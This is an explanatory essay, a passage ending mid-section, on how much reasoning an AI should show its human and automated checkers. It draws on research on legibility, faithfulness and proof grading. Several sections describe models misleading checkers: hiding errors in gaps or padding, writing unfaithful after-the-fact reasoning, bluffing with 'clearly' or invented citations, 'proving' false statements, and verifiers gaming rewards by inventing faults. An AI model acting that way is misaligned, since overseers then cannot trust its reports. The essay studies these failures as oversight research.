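# How much justification an AI should show the people and programs that check its work

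## What it means to show enough for a checker

An AI system's justification is the set of reasons it gives with an answer so that someone else can judge whether the answer is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that doctors, lawyers and scientists increasingly treat such justifications as evidence. Every justification leaves something out, and what it leaves out affects whether a checker can find a mistake. Researchers disagree about how much a model should show, and the disagreement matters more now that models produce work that many of their checkers could not do themselves.

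### One problem at three levels of detail

A baker fills 16 trays with 12 rolls each. A café takes 42 of the rolls. The baker packs the rest in bags of 10 and sells each bag for $4. How much money do the bags bring in?

The right answer is $60. Suppose that a model makes one slip: it adds 160 and 32 and gets 182 instead of 192, which leads it to $56. It could give the answer alone:

- The bags bring in $56.

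It could give four steps:

1. The trays hold 16 × 12 = 182 rolls.
2. After the café's order, 182 − 42 = 140 rolls remain.
3. They fill 140 ÷ 10 = 14 bags.
4. The bags bring in 14 × $4 = $56.

Or it could give fifteen:

1. The baker has 16 trays.
2. Each tray holds 12 rolls.
3. The number of rolls is therefore 16 × 12.
4. 12 is 10 + 2.
5. 16 × 10 = 160.
6. 16 × 2 = 32.
7. 160 + 32 = 182.
8. The baker therefore has 182 rolls.
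9. The café takes 42 rolls.
10. The number left is therefore 182 − 42.
11. 182 − 42 = 140.
12. Each bag holds 10 rolls.
13. 140 ÷ 10 = 14, so there are 14 bags.
14. Each bag sells for $4.
15. 14 × $4 = $56.

The bare answer gives the checker no working to inspect. The $56 figure is believable and corresponds to a whole number of bags, so a quick plausibility check won't reveal the mistake. The checker has to solve the problem from scratch to catch it.

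The four-step version shows the plan, so the checker would see at once if the model had left out the café. The actual error is in the first line, and the checker must multiply 16 by 12 to catch it. Checking only the last digit wouldn't reveal the error, because 182 correctly ends in 2. The other three lines follow correctly from the wrong number.

The faulty line in the fifteen-step version, 160 + 32 = 182, is easy to correct, but it is the seventh line, and five of the others only repeat the problem. A checker who reads every line with equal care will find the error, but one who has begun to skim may miss it and will also have more trouble picking out the plan.

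### Steps, and the gaps between them

A checker judges the answer, and can be a person, a language model, or a proof-checking program that accepts only lines that follow by fixed rules. A step is one stated move from what the checker already has to something new. Granularity is how finely the justification is divided into steps, and so how much each step leaves the checker to infer. It differs from length, since the lines that repeat the baker's problem make the justification longer without dividing it more finely.

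Researchers who count steps usually split the text at typographic breaks. For example, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, split it at the ends of sentences. This is convenient, but one sentence can hold several inferences, so a sentence count is only a rough guide to granularity.

A skipped step is an inference that the conclusion depends on but the justification does not show. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper about the worked solutions used to train language models, formalizes this with a test V(sₖ, sₖ₊₁), which is true if the move from step sₖ to the next step sₖ₊₁ is detailed enough and logically sound. A move that fails the test is a "thought leap", and repairing it means inserting one or more steps so that every move along the new chain passes. The paper attributes many leaps to experts leaving out what they find trivial,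 often without noticing. In one of its examples, a solution to a dice problem uses the number 15 without showing where it came from.

V takes only two steps as inputs, which is a weakness because whether a move is detailed enough also depends on who has to follow it. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) accounts for the reader with a "jumpiness" score, which measures how hard a small language model would find the transition from the reasoning so far to the next step. The line 16 × 12 = 192 is a single easy step for an accountant, but for a child who has not learned to multiply two-digit numbers, it skips everything between lines 4 and 7 of the long version. A writer can also hide the gap with a phrase such as "clearly" or "it is trivial that", which implies that readers could supply the argument but doesn't help them do so.

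### Two ways for checking to fail

A checker can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company OpenAI, borrows its terms for avoiding these errors from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak party questions a strong one that it does not trust. Completeness means the checker accepts correct answers that come with a proper justification, and soundness means it rejects wrong answers, however the writer argues for them.

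Completeness fails when a checker rejects a good justification. For example, a model might correctly reason that 16 trays make 19.2 bags, that the café takes 4.2 bags, and that the remaining 15 bags bring in $60, only for a checker to mark the answer wrong, objecting that nobody can sell a fifth of a bag. Some correct answers may have no adequate justification in words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but cannot explain to others.

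As an example of a failure of soundness, suppose a model argues that each tray of 12 rolls fills one bag of 10, so 16 trays fill 16 bags. It then subtracts the café's 42 rolls as 4 bags and 2 loose rolls, leaving 12 bags, worth $48. Every sum is right, so a checker who tests only the sums will accept the answer. But the model has left out the 2 rolls left over from each tray. After the café takes its 2 loose rolls, 30 of these remain, enough for three more bags.

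Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker can be perfectly complete by accepting everything or perfectly sound by rejecting everything. People and language models working in ordinary prose cannot be expected to achieve both perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues use approximate versions, in which the checker accepts most correct solutions and few of the wrong ones that a limited effort at deception can produce. Completeness concerns a writer who is trying to help, while soundness covers every writer of the same general kind, including one trying to fool the checker.

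Completeness and soundness have other meanings in related research. In *Mind the Gap*, a chain of reasoning is complete if it skips no steps. In older work on explanation, which Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) review in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an explanation is sound if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes the whole truth. These definitions describe the text alone, but for checking, completeness and soundness are properties of a writer and a checker as a pair, so a justification that works for one checker may fail with another.

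The same holds for legibility, which is how easily a given checker can tell from a justification whether the answer is correct. Roytburg and colleagues rightly complain that researchers use this word inconsistently. Some mean that a person can read and follow the text, and ask an AI judge to estimate that. Others have the judge look for meaningless passages. Both requirements are weaker, since the argument for $48 is easy to read and contains no nonsense but is still misleading. Roytburg and colleagues make a similar point about text that is coherent from line to line but skips reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. They also observe that "the answer is 5" is as concise as possible but contains no reasoning, so brevity is no better as a test.

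### Checking the answer and learning how the model reached it

People want an AI's stated reasoning to show whether the answer is right and how the model reached it, and they often confuse the two. A justification of the kind described so far serves the first purpose. The second requires a faithful report, one that matches the process that actually produced the answer. *ReFIne* (2025), a proposal for training more trustworthy reasoning models, separately requires that readers be able to follow and verify the reasoning and that the reasoning reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Kirchner and colleagues note that reasoning can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

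An AI's account of its work can be checkable without being faithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines what happens inside the company's model Claude when it adds two numbers. Claude works along parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the total and another determining the last digit. When someone asks how it did the sum, Claude describes the method taught in schools, which is a good way to check the total but is not the method Claude used.

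The same thing can happen with a longer argument. A model might recall from its training that the answer to the baker's problem is $60 and then write four correct steps that lead there. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test of whether written reasoning is faithful, classes this as post-hoc rationalisation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents faithful reasoning as the path P → C → A, in which the prompt P affects the answer A through the written reasoning C. Unfaithful reasoning has a shortcut, P → A, and the written reasoning may be enough to determine the answer without having caused it. The shortcut does no harm to someone who only wants to know what the bags brought in, because the four steps are correct regardless of who wrote them or why.

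A model's explanation can easily be faithful but useless to a checker. "This looks like a problem I have seen before, and the answer to that one was $60" could be an exact report of what the model did, but it gives the checker no grounds for accepting $60.

Faithfulness and legibility tend to support each other. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) argues that if the answer depends on the written steps, those steps must contain what is needed to reach it, which should make them easier to follow. But Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that readable steps don't necessarily show how the model reached its answer. Two sentences in which a model stops to check itself can look equally important when only one of them changed the answer.

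What a person needs to know depends on what they are judging. They can judge a proof by checking its steps. But to decide whether to trust the model on the next question, or whether it relied on something it should have ignored, they need to know how it actually reached its answer. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company asks that Claude's visible reasoning reflect the reasoning that really drives its behaviour.

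One way to handle the conflict is to solve the problem in one text and justify the answer in another. The checker then need not read the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that one model could solve the problem without having to keep its trace readable, and a second could turn that trace into a justification for people. They suggest this because training the trace itself to be readable may make the model less accurate, and may also teach it to hide its intentions there. Users of several leading proprietary models already see something similar, since the companies release only summaries of the traces. Roytburg and colleagues left those models out of their study for that reason.

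### When the model is stronger than its checker

The level of detail hardly matters for the baker's problem, because any adult who doubts the answer can ignore the justification and work out the sum. Checkers lose that option as models come to solve problems that the checkers can't. They then have to rely on the justification, and wherever it has a gap, they must either trust the model or reject an answer that may be correct.

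Limited reading time makes this problem worse, because finer steps require less skill from the checker but more reading. Fifteen lines are tolerable for a sum about bread rolls, but a research-level proof in equally small steps could be too long for anyone to read with care. A version with larger steps might fit on a page that only a few specialists could judge. So a developer cannot solve the problem just by telling the model to write more or to write less.

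The writer may also be trying to persuade the checker. Before today's language models existed, Narayanan and colleagues studied how people verify machine explanations. They noted that explanations sometimes serve to persuade, but set that use aside. That is harder to do now, because a model trained on its checkers' approval is rewarded for whatever wins it. A persuasive writer can hide a fault in a gap, as in the argument for $48, or in a mass of correct but tedious detail. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and adds that people's ability to trust AIs matters more as AIs become more capable than humans. This rule may make manipulation rarer, but a checker who sees only the justification cannot tell whether the model followed it.

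### Four views and the questions that divide them

There are four main views on how much a model should show:

- It should spell out every step, so that the checker never has to supply an inference and no error can hide in a gap.
- It should fit the detail to the reader, leaving out what that reader can easily fill in and stating what that reader cannot.
- Its training should settle the level, by rewarding a strong model (the prover) for correct solutions that a weaker one (the verifier) can recognise as correct.
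- It should begin with a short justification and expand any step that the checker asks about.

Much of the disagreement depends on facts about people and models. One question is whether more detail helps people catch errors or makes them more likely to accept wrong answers, which researchers call overreliance. Another is whether models' explanations become easier to check as the models become more capable. If they do, developers could leave the level of detail to general progress; otherwise, someone has to train or design for it. The remaining question arises mainly in mathematics and software, where a program can now check a proof line by line. People disagree about whether passing that check is enough or a person must also be able to follow the argument.

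## The case for spelling out every step

People who want a model to spell out every step argue that a checker can learn little from a gap. Suppose a model answers the baker's problem and writes that the café's order "clearly" leaves 150 rolls. It may have multiplied 16 by 12 and subtracted 42, or it may have guessed, and the sentence reads the same either way. Checkers have to do the calculation themselves, and those who can't do it cannot tell whether the model left out an easy argument or had none.

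Gaps also let a false conclusion come after a series of true lines, as in the argument that the bags bring in $48. A justification without gaps rules this out. If the starting facts are true and the conclusion is false, at least one line must fail to follow from the lines before it. A patient checker can find that line by checking the lines one at a time, even without being able to solve the problem.

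A checker can rely partly on a human author's reputation. A mathematician who writes "a direct computation gives" has probably done the computation. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) had an experienced evaluator read proofs by several models for *QED-Nano*, a project to train a small model to write proofs. The evaluator would have accepted that phrase from an expert, but found that it made a language model's proof much harder to verify.

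Models also seldom report failing to solve a problem. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions to competition problems and found only 114 in which the model wrote that it could not solve the problem. OpenAI's o3 produced all but five of those. A gap in a model's proof is therefore poor evidence that the model had an argument and left it out.

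### Lamport's structured proofs

Mathematicians had the same trouble with each other's proofs long before language models. In *How to Write a Proof* (1993), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a layout meant to make it harder to prove false things. He came to it while writing proofs that algorithms work correctly, which are rarely deep but contain many details. In a note on the paper, he recalls that with the usual mixture of prose and formulas, he lost track of what he had and had not proved.

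In a structured proof, every statement has a number and its own proof, which names the earlier statements it relies on. If that proof is longer than a line or two, it becomes another numbered list, one level down. The last step at each level is "Q.E.D.", which stands for the statement being proved at that level.

Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, applies the method to a short result from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*, that a function increases on any interval where its slope is positive. Here is the structured proof in slightly plainer words, where f′(x) is the slope of the function f at x, and I is the interval.

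1. It is enough to take any points a and b in I, with a < b, and show that f(b) > f(a).
   - *Reason:* this is the definition of an increasing function.
2. At some point x between a and b, f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a).
   - 2.1. f has a slope everywhere from a to b. *Reason:* a and b are in I, and f has a slope everywhere in I.
   - 2.2. f is continuous from a to b. *Reason:* 2.1, and the theorem that a function with a slope is continuous.
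   - 2.3. Q.E.D. *Reason:* 2.1, 2.2, a < b, and the Mean Value Theorem.
3. f′(x) > 0.
   - *Reason:* x is in I, where every slope is positive.
4. (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) > 0.
   - *Reason:* 2 and 3.
5. Q.E.D.
   - *Reason:* b − a is positive, so by 4 f(b) − f(a) is positive too, which is what step 1 asked for.

Spivak's own proof takes four sentences. It starts by choosing two points in the interval but never explains why proving something about two points proves the result. It also leaves the reader to notice that the Mean Value Theorem requires continuity, which comes from a theorem 36 pages earlier. The proof is correct, and a mathematician fills these gaps without noticing. Lamport says he would not normally structure so short a proof for his own readers. But Spivak was writing for first-year students, and the extra reasons in Lamport's first structured version took up only about 40%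 more space on the page.

Lamport decides how much detail a proof needs by imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion. His rule of thumb in the 1993 paper is to expand the proof until the lowest statements are obvious, and then go one level further. He adds the extra level because writers want to believe their theorems and will accept a statement as obvious when it is merely familiar.

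Lamport's main evidence is a half-page proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, a basic result about the sizes of infinite sets, in John Kelley's well-known topology textbook. Lamport had once expanded this proof for a class and found, five pages in, that it was wrong. Some twenty years later he reread it several times and saw nothing wrong. He then began rewriting it as a structured proof and found the error again within minutes. When he and Martín Abadi restructured proofs they had already written in the ordinary way, they found serious mistakes in almost every one, although the theorems themselves were true. In their next project, conjectures that had looked sound on the blackboard turned out to be false.

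This evidence comes from Lamport's experience with his own method, and most of it concerns writers who find mistakes in their own proofs as they write them out. Someone who only reads a structured proof gets less from it. One mathematician told Lamport that he had looked for Kelley's error by writing a structured proof and failed. He found it after hours of work, when Lamport asked to see the proof and he had to type it up for another reader.

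The benefit to the writer may also not carry over well to AI. A person who has to give a reason for a line tends to notice when they can't find one, but a language model can write a false reason instead. The method still helps the checker in that case, because the checker can test a false reason but would have to guess at a missing one.

In *Computer-Hindered Verification (Humans Can Do It Too)*, Lamport places structured proofs halfway between ordinary proofs, which are easy to write but often wrong, and machine-checked proofs, which were then very hard to write even for true theorems.

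### Appeals to obviousness

Writers use "clearly", "trivially" and "it is easy to see" for several reasons. The argument may be so short that spelling it out would insult the reader, or it may be long and dull. The writer may believe the claim without having checked it, or may have tried to prove it and failed. The checker can't tell from the phrase which of these is true, and the phrase may make them reluctant to admit that the step isn't clear.

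In the QED-Nano evaluation, the model worked on a geometry problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), using a procedure that let it revise its attempts. It wrote pages of algebra and skipped major calculations with phrases such as "A straightforward (though lengthy) algebraic simplification shows that". The automated grader gave the proof 7 points out of 7. The human evaluator gave it 0 because it used one letter for two different things, contained a false formula, and skipped nontrivial computations.

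A reference can stand in for an argument, just as "clearly" can. Dekoninck and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 solutions, many of which had nothing to do with geometry. The citations appeared where the model seemed to have got stuck. Examples can also stand in for an argument. In another solution, xAI's Grok 3 Mini tested a claim about all acute-angled triangles on a few of them, attributed the mismatches to rounding errors, and concluded from "symmetry" that the claim held in general.

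Writers and checkers need a shared standard for which steps need no argument. Banning words like "clearly" would not solve the problem, because a model could still leave out the argument, and the checker would lose the one sign that something is missing.

The logician Martin Davis proposed one for computer programs that check proofs, in *Obvious Logical Inferences* (1981). A general premise covers many cases, and to use it a reasoner has to apply it to particular things. Davis counts an inference as obvious if someone can prove it correct while applying each premise to particular things no more than once. (Strictly, the limit of one instance applies to each clause, meaning each of the either-or statements into which logicians break up the premises and the denial of the conclusion.)

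For example, take the rule that if one person is older than a second, and the second is older than a third, then the first is older than the third. If Ann is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Cara, then Ann is older than Cara. This inference passes Davis's test because it applies the rule once, to Ann, Ben and Cara. If Cara is also older than Dan, then Ann is older than Dan. This conclusion is just as true, but the inference fails the test because it applies the rule twice, first to show that Ann is older than Cara and then to get from Cara to Dan. A writer working to Davis's standard would have to state the intermediate result that Ann is older than Cara.

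Piotr Rudnicki's *Obvious Inferences* (1987), written with programs for teaching logic and mathematics in mind, defines its own class of obvious inferences and compares it with other proposals. From the definition, it derives a procedure that a program can use to decide whether an inference belongs to the class. Writer and checker can then settle whether a step is small enough without arguing about it, which they can't do when the writer just says "clearly".

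But Davis's test doesn't always match what people find obvious. Most children can see that Ann is older than Dan, yet that inference fails the test. Now suppose that someone writes out the rules of a Sudoku separately for every cell and every digit, adds the printed clues, and concludes that the middle cell contains a 7. None of these premises is general, so the inference needs no more than one instance of each, and it passes however hard the puzzle is. The test limits how often a reasoner can reuse a rule, but not how many facts a reader must hold in mind or how hard it is to find the ones that matter.

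A standard defined by a procedure suits a checker that is a program. When people check the work, someone has to decide whose sense of what is obvious counts.

### Grading rules that count a gap against the writer

The Open Proof Corpus leaves that decision to experts. Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 problems, most from high-school olympiads and the rest from university competitions. Thirteen judges, who had all competed in the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, spent four weeks marking the proofs correct or incorrect.

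The judges worked to written rules. A proof passes if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7 in ordinary olympiad marking, so it can survive a couple of small faults at a point each. Small faults include:

- a slip in calculation that is easy to repair;
- a missed special case that is easy to settle;
- a skipped step that takes little thought or work to fill in.

A proof fails if it does any of the following:

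- calls a step trivial when the reason for it is not immediately obvious;
- leaves out heavy algebra, even if it describes the method;
- extends a pattern to all cases without describing the pattern exactly and proving what it needs;
- relies on a theorem that does not exist or that a quick search would not turn up.

Under the last rule, if a model skipped a step or called it trivial despite instructions not to, the judge was to assume that the model did not know how to derive it. This rule applies the argument at the start of this section. A judge can't tell whether the model had the missing argument, so the doubt counts against the model. The rule is fair because the models were told that judges would treat an unexplained step as one the model could not explain, and that admitting uncertainty was much better than making a false claim.

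However, the rules do not demand every step. A proof loses a point for silently omitting a step the judge can easily fill in, but it fails entirely if it claims that a hard step is easy. The harsher penalty for the false claim seems right for a checker who wants to know how far to trust the writer, because the claim misstates how much work remains. "Immediately obvious" means obvious to a former olympiad contestant, so a proof that passes may have gaps that most adults could not fill.

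Two of the judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and reached the same verdict in 90.4% of cases. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², and p is about 5%. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, not because they had read the rules differently. This suggests people can apply a rule about gaps consistently, at least when they share a background.

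The main results were these:

- The judges accepted 43% of the proofs.
- On problems with a definite final answer, requiring a valid proof as well cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two had found about equally many right answers.
- OpenAI's GPT-5, as a judge, matched the human verdict on 90.8% of test proofs when it took the majority of five attempts. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the corpus reached 88.1%.
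- When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 60 hard problems and compared them in pairs to pick the best, the share of correct proofs rose from 26% to 47%.

The gap between right answers and valid proofs supports asking for steps, because a checker who saw only the answers would have rated o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about the same. But the size of the gap depends partly on the corpus's rules, under which a proof counts as incorrect whether it contains a false statement or only leaves out algebra that the model could have done.

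In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) reused these rules to study how models respond when asked to prove something false. They altered 2025 competition problems to produce 504 false but plausible statements. GPT-5, the best of the ten models they tried, "proved" the false statement 29% of the time instead of objecting.

This test uses the corpus's rules in three places. The instructions to the models repeat the requirement to explain every step and skip no computation. The researchers used the small judge trained on the corpus to grade proofs of the original, true statements. In one experiment, a model wrote four answers to each problem and picked the best in a knockout. The prompt for picking copies the corpus's lists of small and serious faults, and its assumption that a model can't derive what it calls trivial. A separate judge with different instructions decided whether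 a model had accepted a false statement.

Knockout selection reduced the rate of false proofs by 5.4% for one model and 8.6% for another. The reductions would have been much larger if the judge had picked an objection whenever one of the four answers contained one, but it often chose a proof of the false statement instead. Any proof of a false statement must have a fault, and the judge's prompt described the kinds of fault to look for. Detailed steps and strict rules make it possible for a checker to find the fault, but they don't guarantee that it will.

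### Training models to write the steps

Developers can also train a model using rewards from a grader that counts gaps as faults. The early work graded one step at a time. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared two ways of training a model to score solutions to school competition problems. In outcome supervision, the scoring model learns only whether the final answer was right. In process supervision, it learns from people's ratings of each step as good, bad or neutral. The researchers gathered about 800,000 of these ratings on 75,000 solutions.

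The trained scorer estimates the probability p that each step is correct, and the score of a solution with n steps is the product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time with process supervision and 72.4% with outcome supervision. Taking the most common answer instead gave the right one 69.6% of the time. They did not use this scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions.

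Although the method is meant to check every step, multiplying the step scores can favour solutions with fewer steps. If the scorer is 98% sure of every step, the four-line solution to the baker's problem scores 0.98⁴, or about 0.92, while the fifteen-line version scores 0.98¹⁵, or about 0.74. Dividing the work more finely lowers the score unless the scorer becomes more confident about each smaller step.

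Later systems grade the whole proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to write a critique of a proof and then give it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. If s is the score from a human expert and s′ is the verifier's, the verifier earns

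R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This leaves a loophole. A verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns full reward even if it has invented the faults in its critique. The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults are real and justify the score. The verifier's full reward became

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 if not, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

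The model that writes the proofs must also grade itself. It produces a proof and then a critique of that proof with a score, and earns

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

Here R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z scores the model's self-critique in the same way as the verifier's own critiques. It is high if the model's score for its own proof is close to the verifier's and the faults it lists are real. Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0.5 because it omits details. If the self-critique also gives it 0.5 and lists the omissions correctly, the total reward is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the self-critique rates the same proof as perfect, the reward is at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. For a worthless proof, the reward is 0.24 with an accurate self-critique and zero with one that rates the proof as perfect. The formula therefore rewards a model for reporting gaps in its proof, but rewards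 it more for filling them.

Models need this sort of encouragement to criticize their own work. In the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models as judges of both their own and other models' proofs, and three were least accurate on their own. Using a lot of computation on each problem, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition.

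DeepSeek's model has 685 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and its training relied on human judgments at several stages. QED-Nano, from April 2026, has 4 billion. To build it, Qu and colleagues first trained an existing small model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward.

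Another language model scores the finished proof from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme written for that problem, and this score is the reward. One problem asks for a proof that a certain sequence eventually repeats. The scheme gives 4 points for showing that the sequence stays below some limit and 2 for showing that it must then repeat. A proof gets no points for claiming that the sequence repeats because it is bounded if it doesn't prove the bound. The remaining point is for an inequality about the number of divisors, which the scheme explicitly allows a model to state without proof. Each scheme thus sets the level of detail for one problem by listing which steps a proof must argue and which it may assume.

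For each problem the model writes 16 proofs, and training depends on how each one compares with the average of its group. If rᵢⱼ is the score of proof j for problem i, and r̄ᵢ is the average score for that problem, the quantity that matters is

Aᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ − r̄ᵢ

Qu and colleagues used the same quantity to choose a grader. They averaged the difference between a grader's values of A and those based on human marks, so lower is better. The grader they chose scored 1.21 with a prompt that insisted on the marking scheme and 1.57 with a prompt based on the Open Proof Corpus's rules, which was the worst result among the five prompts they tried. General rules about gaps apparently guide an automated grader less well than a list of what the particular proof must contain.

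The table gives the average percentage of available points on two sets of olympiad-level proof problems, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the grader.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| After imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| QED-Nano, after reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| QED-Nano with about 22 times the computation | 56.9 | 62.6 |
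| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7 | 66.7 |

Rewarding complete proofs clearly helped on ProofBench. On IMO-ProofBench, imitation accounts for nearly all of the improvement before the extra computation.

The evaluator found QED-Nano's proofs usually well structured, explicit and easy to follow. One expanded its algebra "maybe a bit too extensively" but was easy to verify despite its length. Proofs from Nomos-1, a larger model, were terser and sometimes elegant, but their mistakes were harder to detect. These are one person's impressions of a small sample, and there were exceptions, such as a very short Nomos-1 proof that left out nothing important.

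### Padding, tedium and the gaps that remain

A grader that takes off points for missing steps may teach a model to write more rather than argue better. The model loses little by adding lines, and any of them might earn a point. QED-Nano's comparison with the group average only partly protects against this. If a grader gives every proof one point too many, the average also rises by one point and the comparison stays the same. But if it gives extra points only to long proofs, those proofs gain relative to the average and the model learns to pad.

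Qu and colleagues looked for signs that their model was exploiting Gemini 3 Pro as a grader and found no clear evidence. The human evaluator agreed with the grader on most problems, though the grader was sometimes a little too lenient. This is reassuring about the finished proofs, but the check did not cover the smaller grader that supplied the rewards in training.

Something like padding appeared at the imitation stage. The training examples were at most 45,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), but the model trained on them often produced hundreds of thousands of tokens, especially when its proof was wrong. It repeated itself or wandered until it reached its length limit, imitating the form of a long proof without the content. Those counts include the reasoning trace, so a checker would not have had to read it all. Reinforcement learning then made the outputs shorter, which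 suggests that rewarding completeness need not produce padding.

Genuine detail can also make a proof too hard for a person to check, even if no step is missing. One QED-Nano proof reduced a geometry problem to a long calculation with coordinates. The expert assigned to check the automated grader wrote that, given the proof's complexity, he or she would "simply trust the LLM judge". There were so many steps that the expert relied on a program, which spelling out the steps was supposed to make unnecessary.

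A referee made a milder form of the complaint about one of Lamport's very detailed proofs, calling it tedious and objecting that it did not separate trivial manipulations from surprising ones. Lamport says he can't recall any objection to structured proofs that rested on a rational argument, but this one does, because the reader can't see where the difficulty lies if every step gets equal space. He in effect concedes the point by recommending a short sketch of the idea before a proof, at any level where it helps. A second referee, brought in to read the proofs, thought the structure might be the only way to make a long proof both detailed and readable.

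Insisting on rigour can also lead to wrong answers. When Qu and colleagues ran QED-Nano with a procedure that repeatedly criticises and rewrites proofs, its score on problems that need only a final answer fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. The procedure rejected answers that took reasonable shortcuts and replaced them with ones that looked more rigorous but were sometimes wrong. But the same procedure raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 61.5% to 69.8%.

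A deeper objection is that every text has gaps. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), Lewis Carroll has the Tortoise accept two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles writes down, as a further premise, that anyone who accepts the first two must accept the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this too and still refuses the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on without end. At some point the reader has to make an inference without a further written premise to justify it. Lamport agrees that a hierarchical proof must stop somewhere, and says that in practice nobody carries one down to the axioms.

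This rules out a literal reading of "every step", but the view can still hold without it. A checker can work with a proof that has gaps, as long as it can fill each one and the writer has not hidden a large one among them. Lamport's rule of going one level past the obvious leaves a margin for misjudging this, and the corpus's rules penalise a writer who misjudges it badly, but neither defines how small a gap must be. Lamport writes that when the aim is to convince somebody else, this depends on how much the reader already knows.

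## The case for fitting the detail to the reader

If the right amount of detail depends on what the reader knows, no single level suits everyone. People who want a model to fit the detail to its reader think unnecessary steps do harm, just as missing steps do, because reading them takes time the checker could have spent on a line that might be wrong.

Suppose that a model works out how much syrup to give a sick child who weighs 18 kg. The dose is 15 mg of the medicine per kilogram, and each millilitre of syrup contains 24 mg. Two lines are enough for a pharmacist:

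1. 18 × 15 = 270 mg
2. 270 ÷ 24 = 11.25 ml

The child's father may also need to know why the dose depends on weight and where to find the strength on the label. A pharmacist given that explanation would have to find the two figures that most need checking, 15 and 24, in a page of things every pharmacist knows. The father could check the arithmetic in the pharmacist's version, but he couldn't tell whether 15 was the right number to multiply by.

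### Saying enough and no more

According to the philosopher Paul Grice, people already fit the detail to the listener in ordinary conversation. In 1975 he described several conventions that speakers follow and expect others to follow. One is the maxim of quantity, which *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) sums up as saying as much as needed and no more.

The maxim suggests that extra detail can mislead as well as bore, because listeners assume a speaker has a reason for including it. A checker who sees three lines explaining why 18 × 15 is 270 may conclude that the multiplication is the risky part, and check less carefully whether 15 is the right number.

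Grice later granted, in *Aspects of Reason* (2001), that more explicit reasoning looks better at first sight, but he thought the proper amount of explicitness lies somewhere between too little and too much. He left open what determines that amount.

Research on teaching suggests that how much explanation helps depends largely on what the reader already knows. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues coined the term "expertise reversal effect" for cases where guidance that helps beginners holds back people who already know the subject. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports on a 2025 meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students who knew little learned more with a lot of support than with a little, by about 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). Students who knew a lot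 learned more with little support, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

One explanation is that new information easily overloads a beginner's working memory, so it helps if a teacher organises the information. People who already know the material don't need that help and may find it constraining.

*The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports an experiment in which 93 students learned statistical data analysis from an introductory text and a computer program. The researchers made some of them "experts" by adding examples and illustrations to the introductory text, and gave some students at each level extra explanations. The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. The "experts" had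 only read a better introduction, so a reader's needs can apparently change within one session.

All this evidence is about learning rather than checking, and an expert who learns little from a redundant explanation might still spot a false line in it. "Support" in teaching also covers much more than the number of steps. The studies make it plausible that the same text can help one reader and hinder another, but they don't establish how many steps a model should write.

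### The gaps that mathematicians accept

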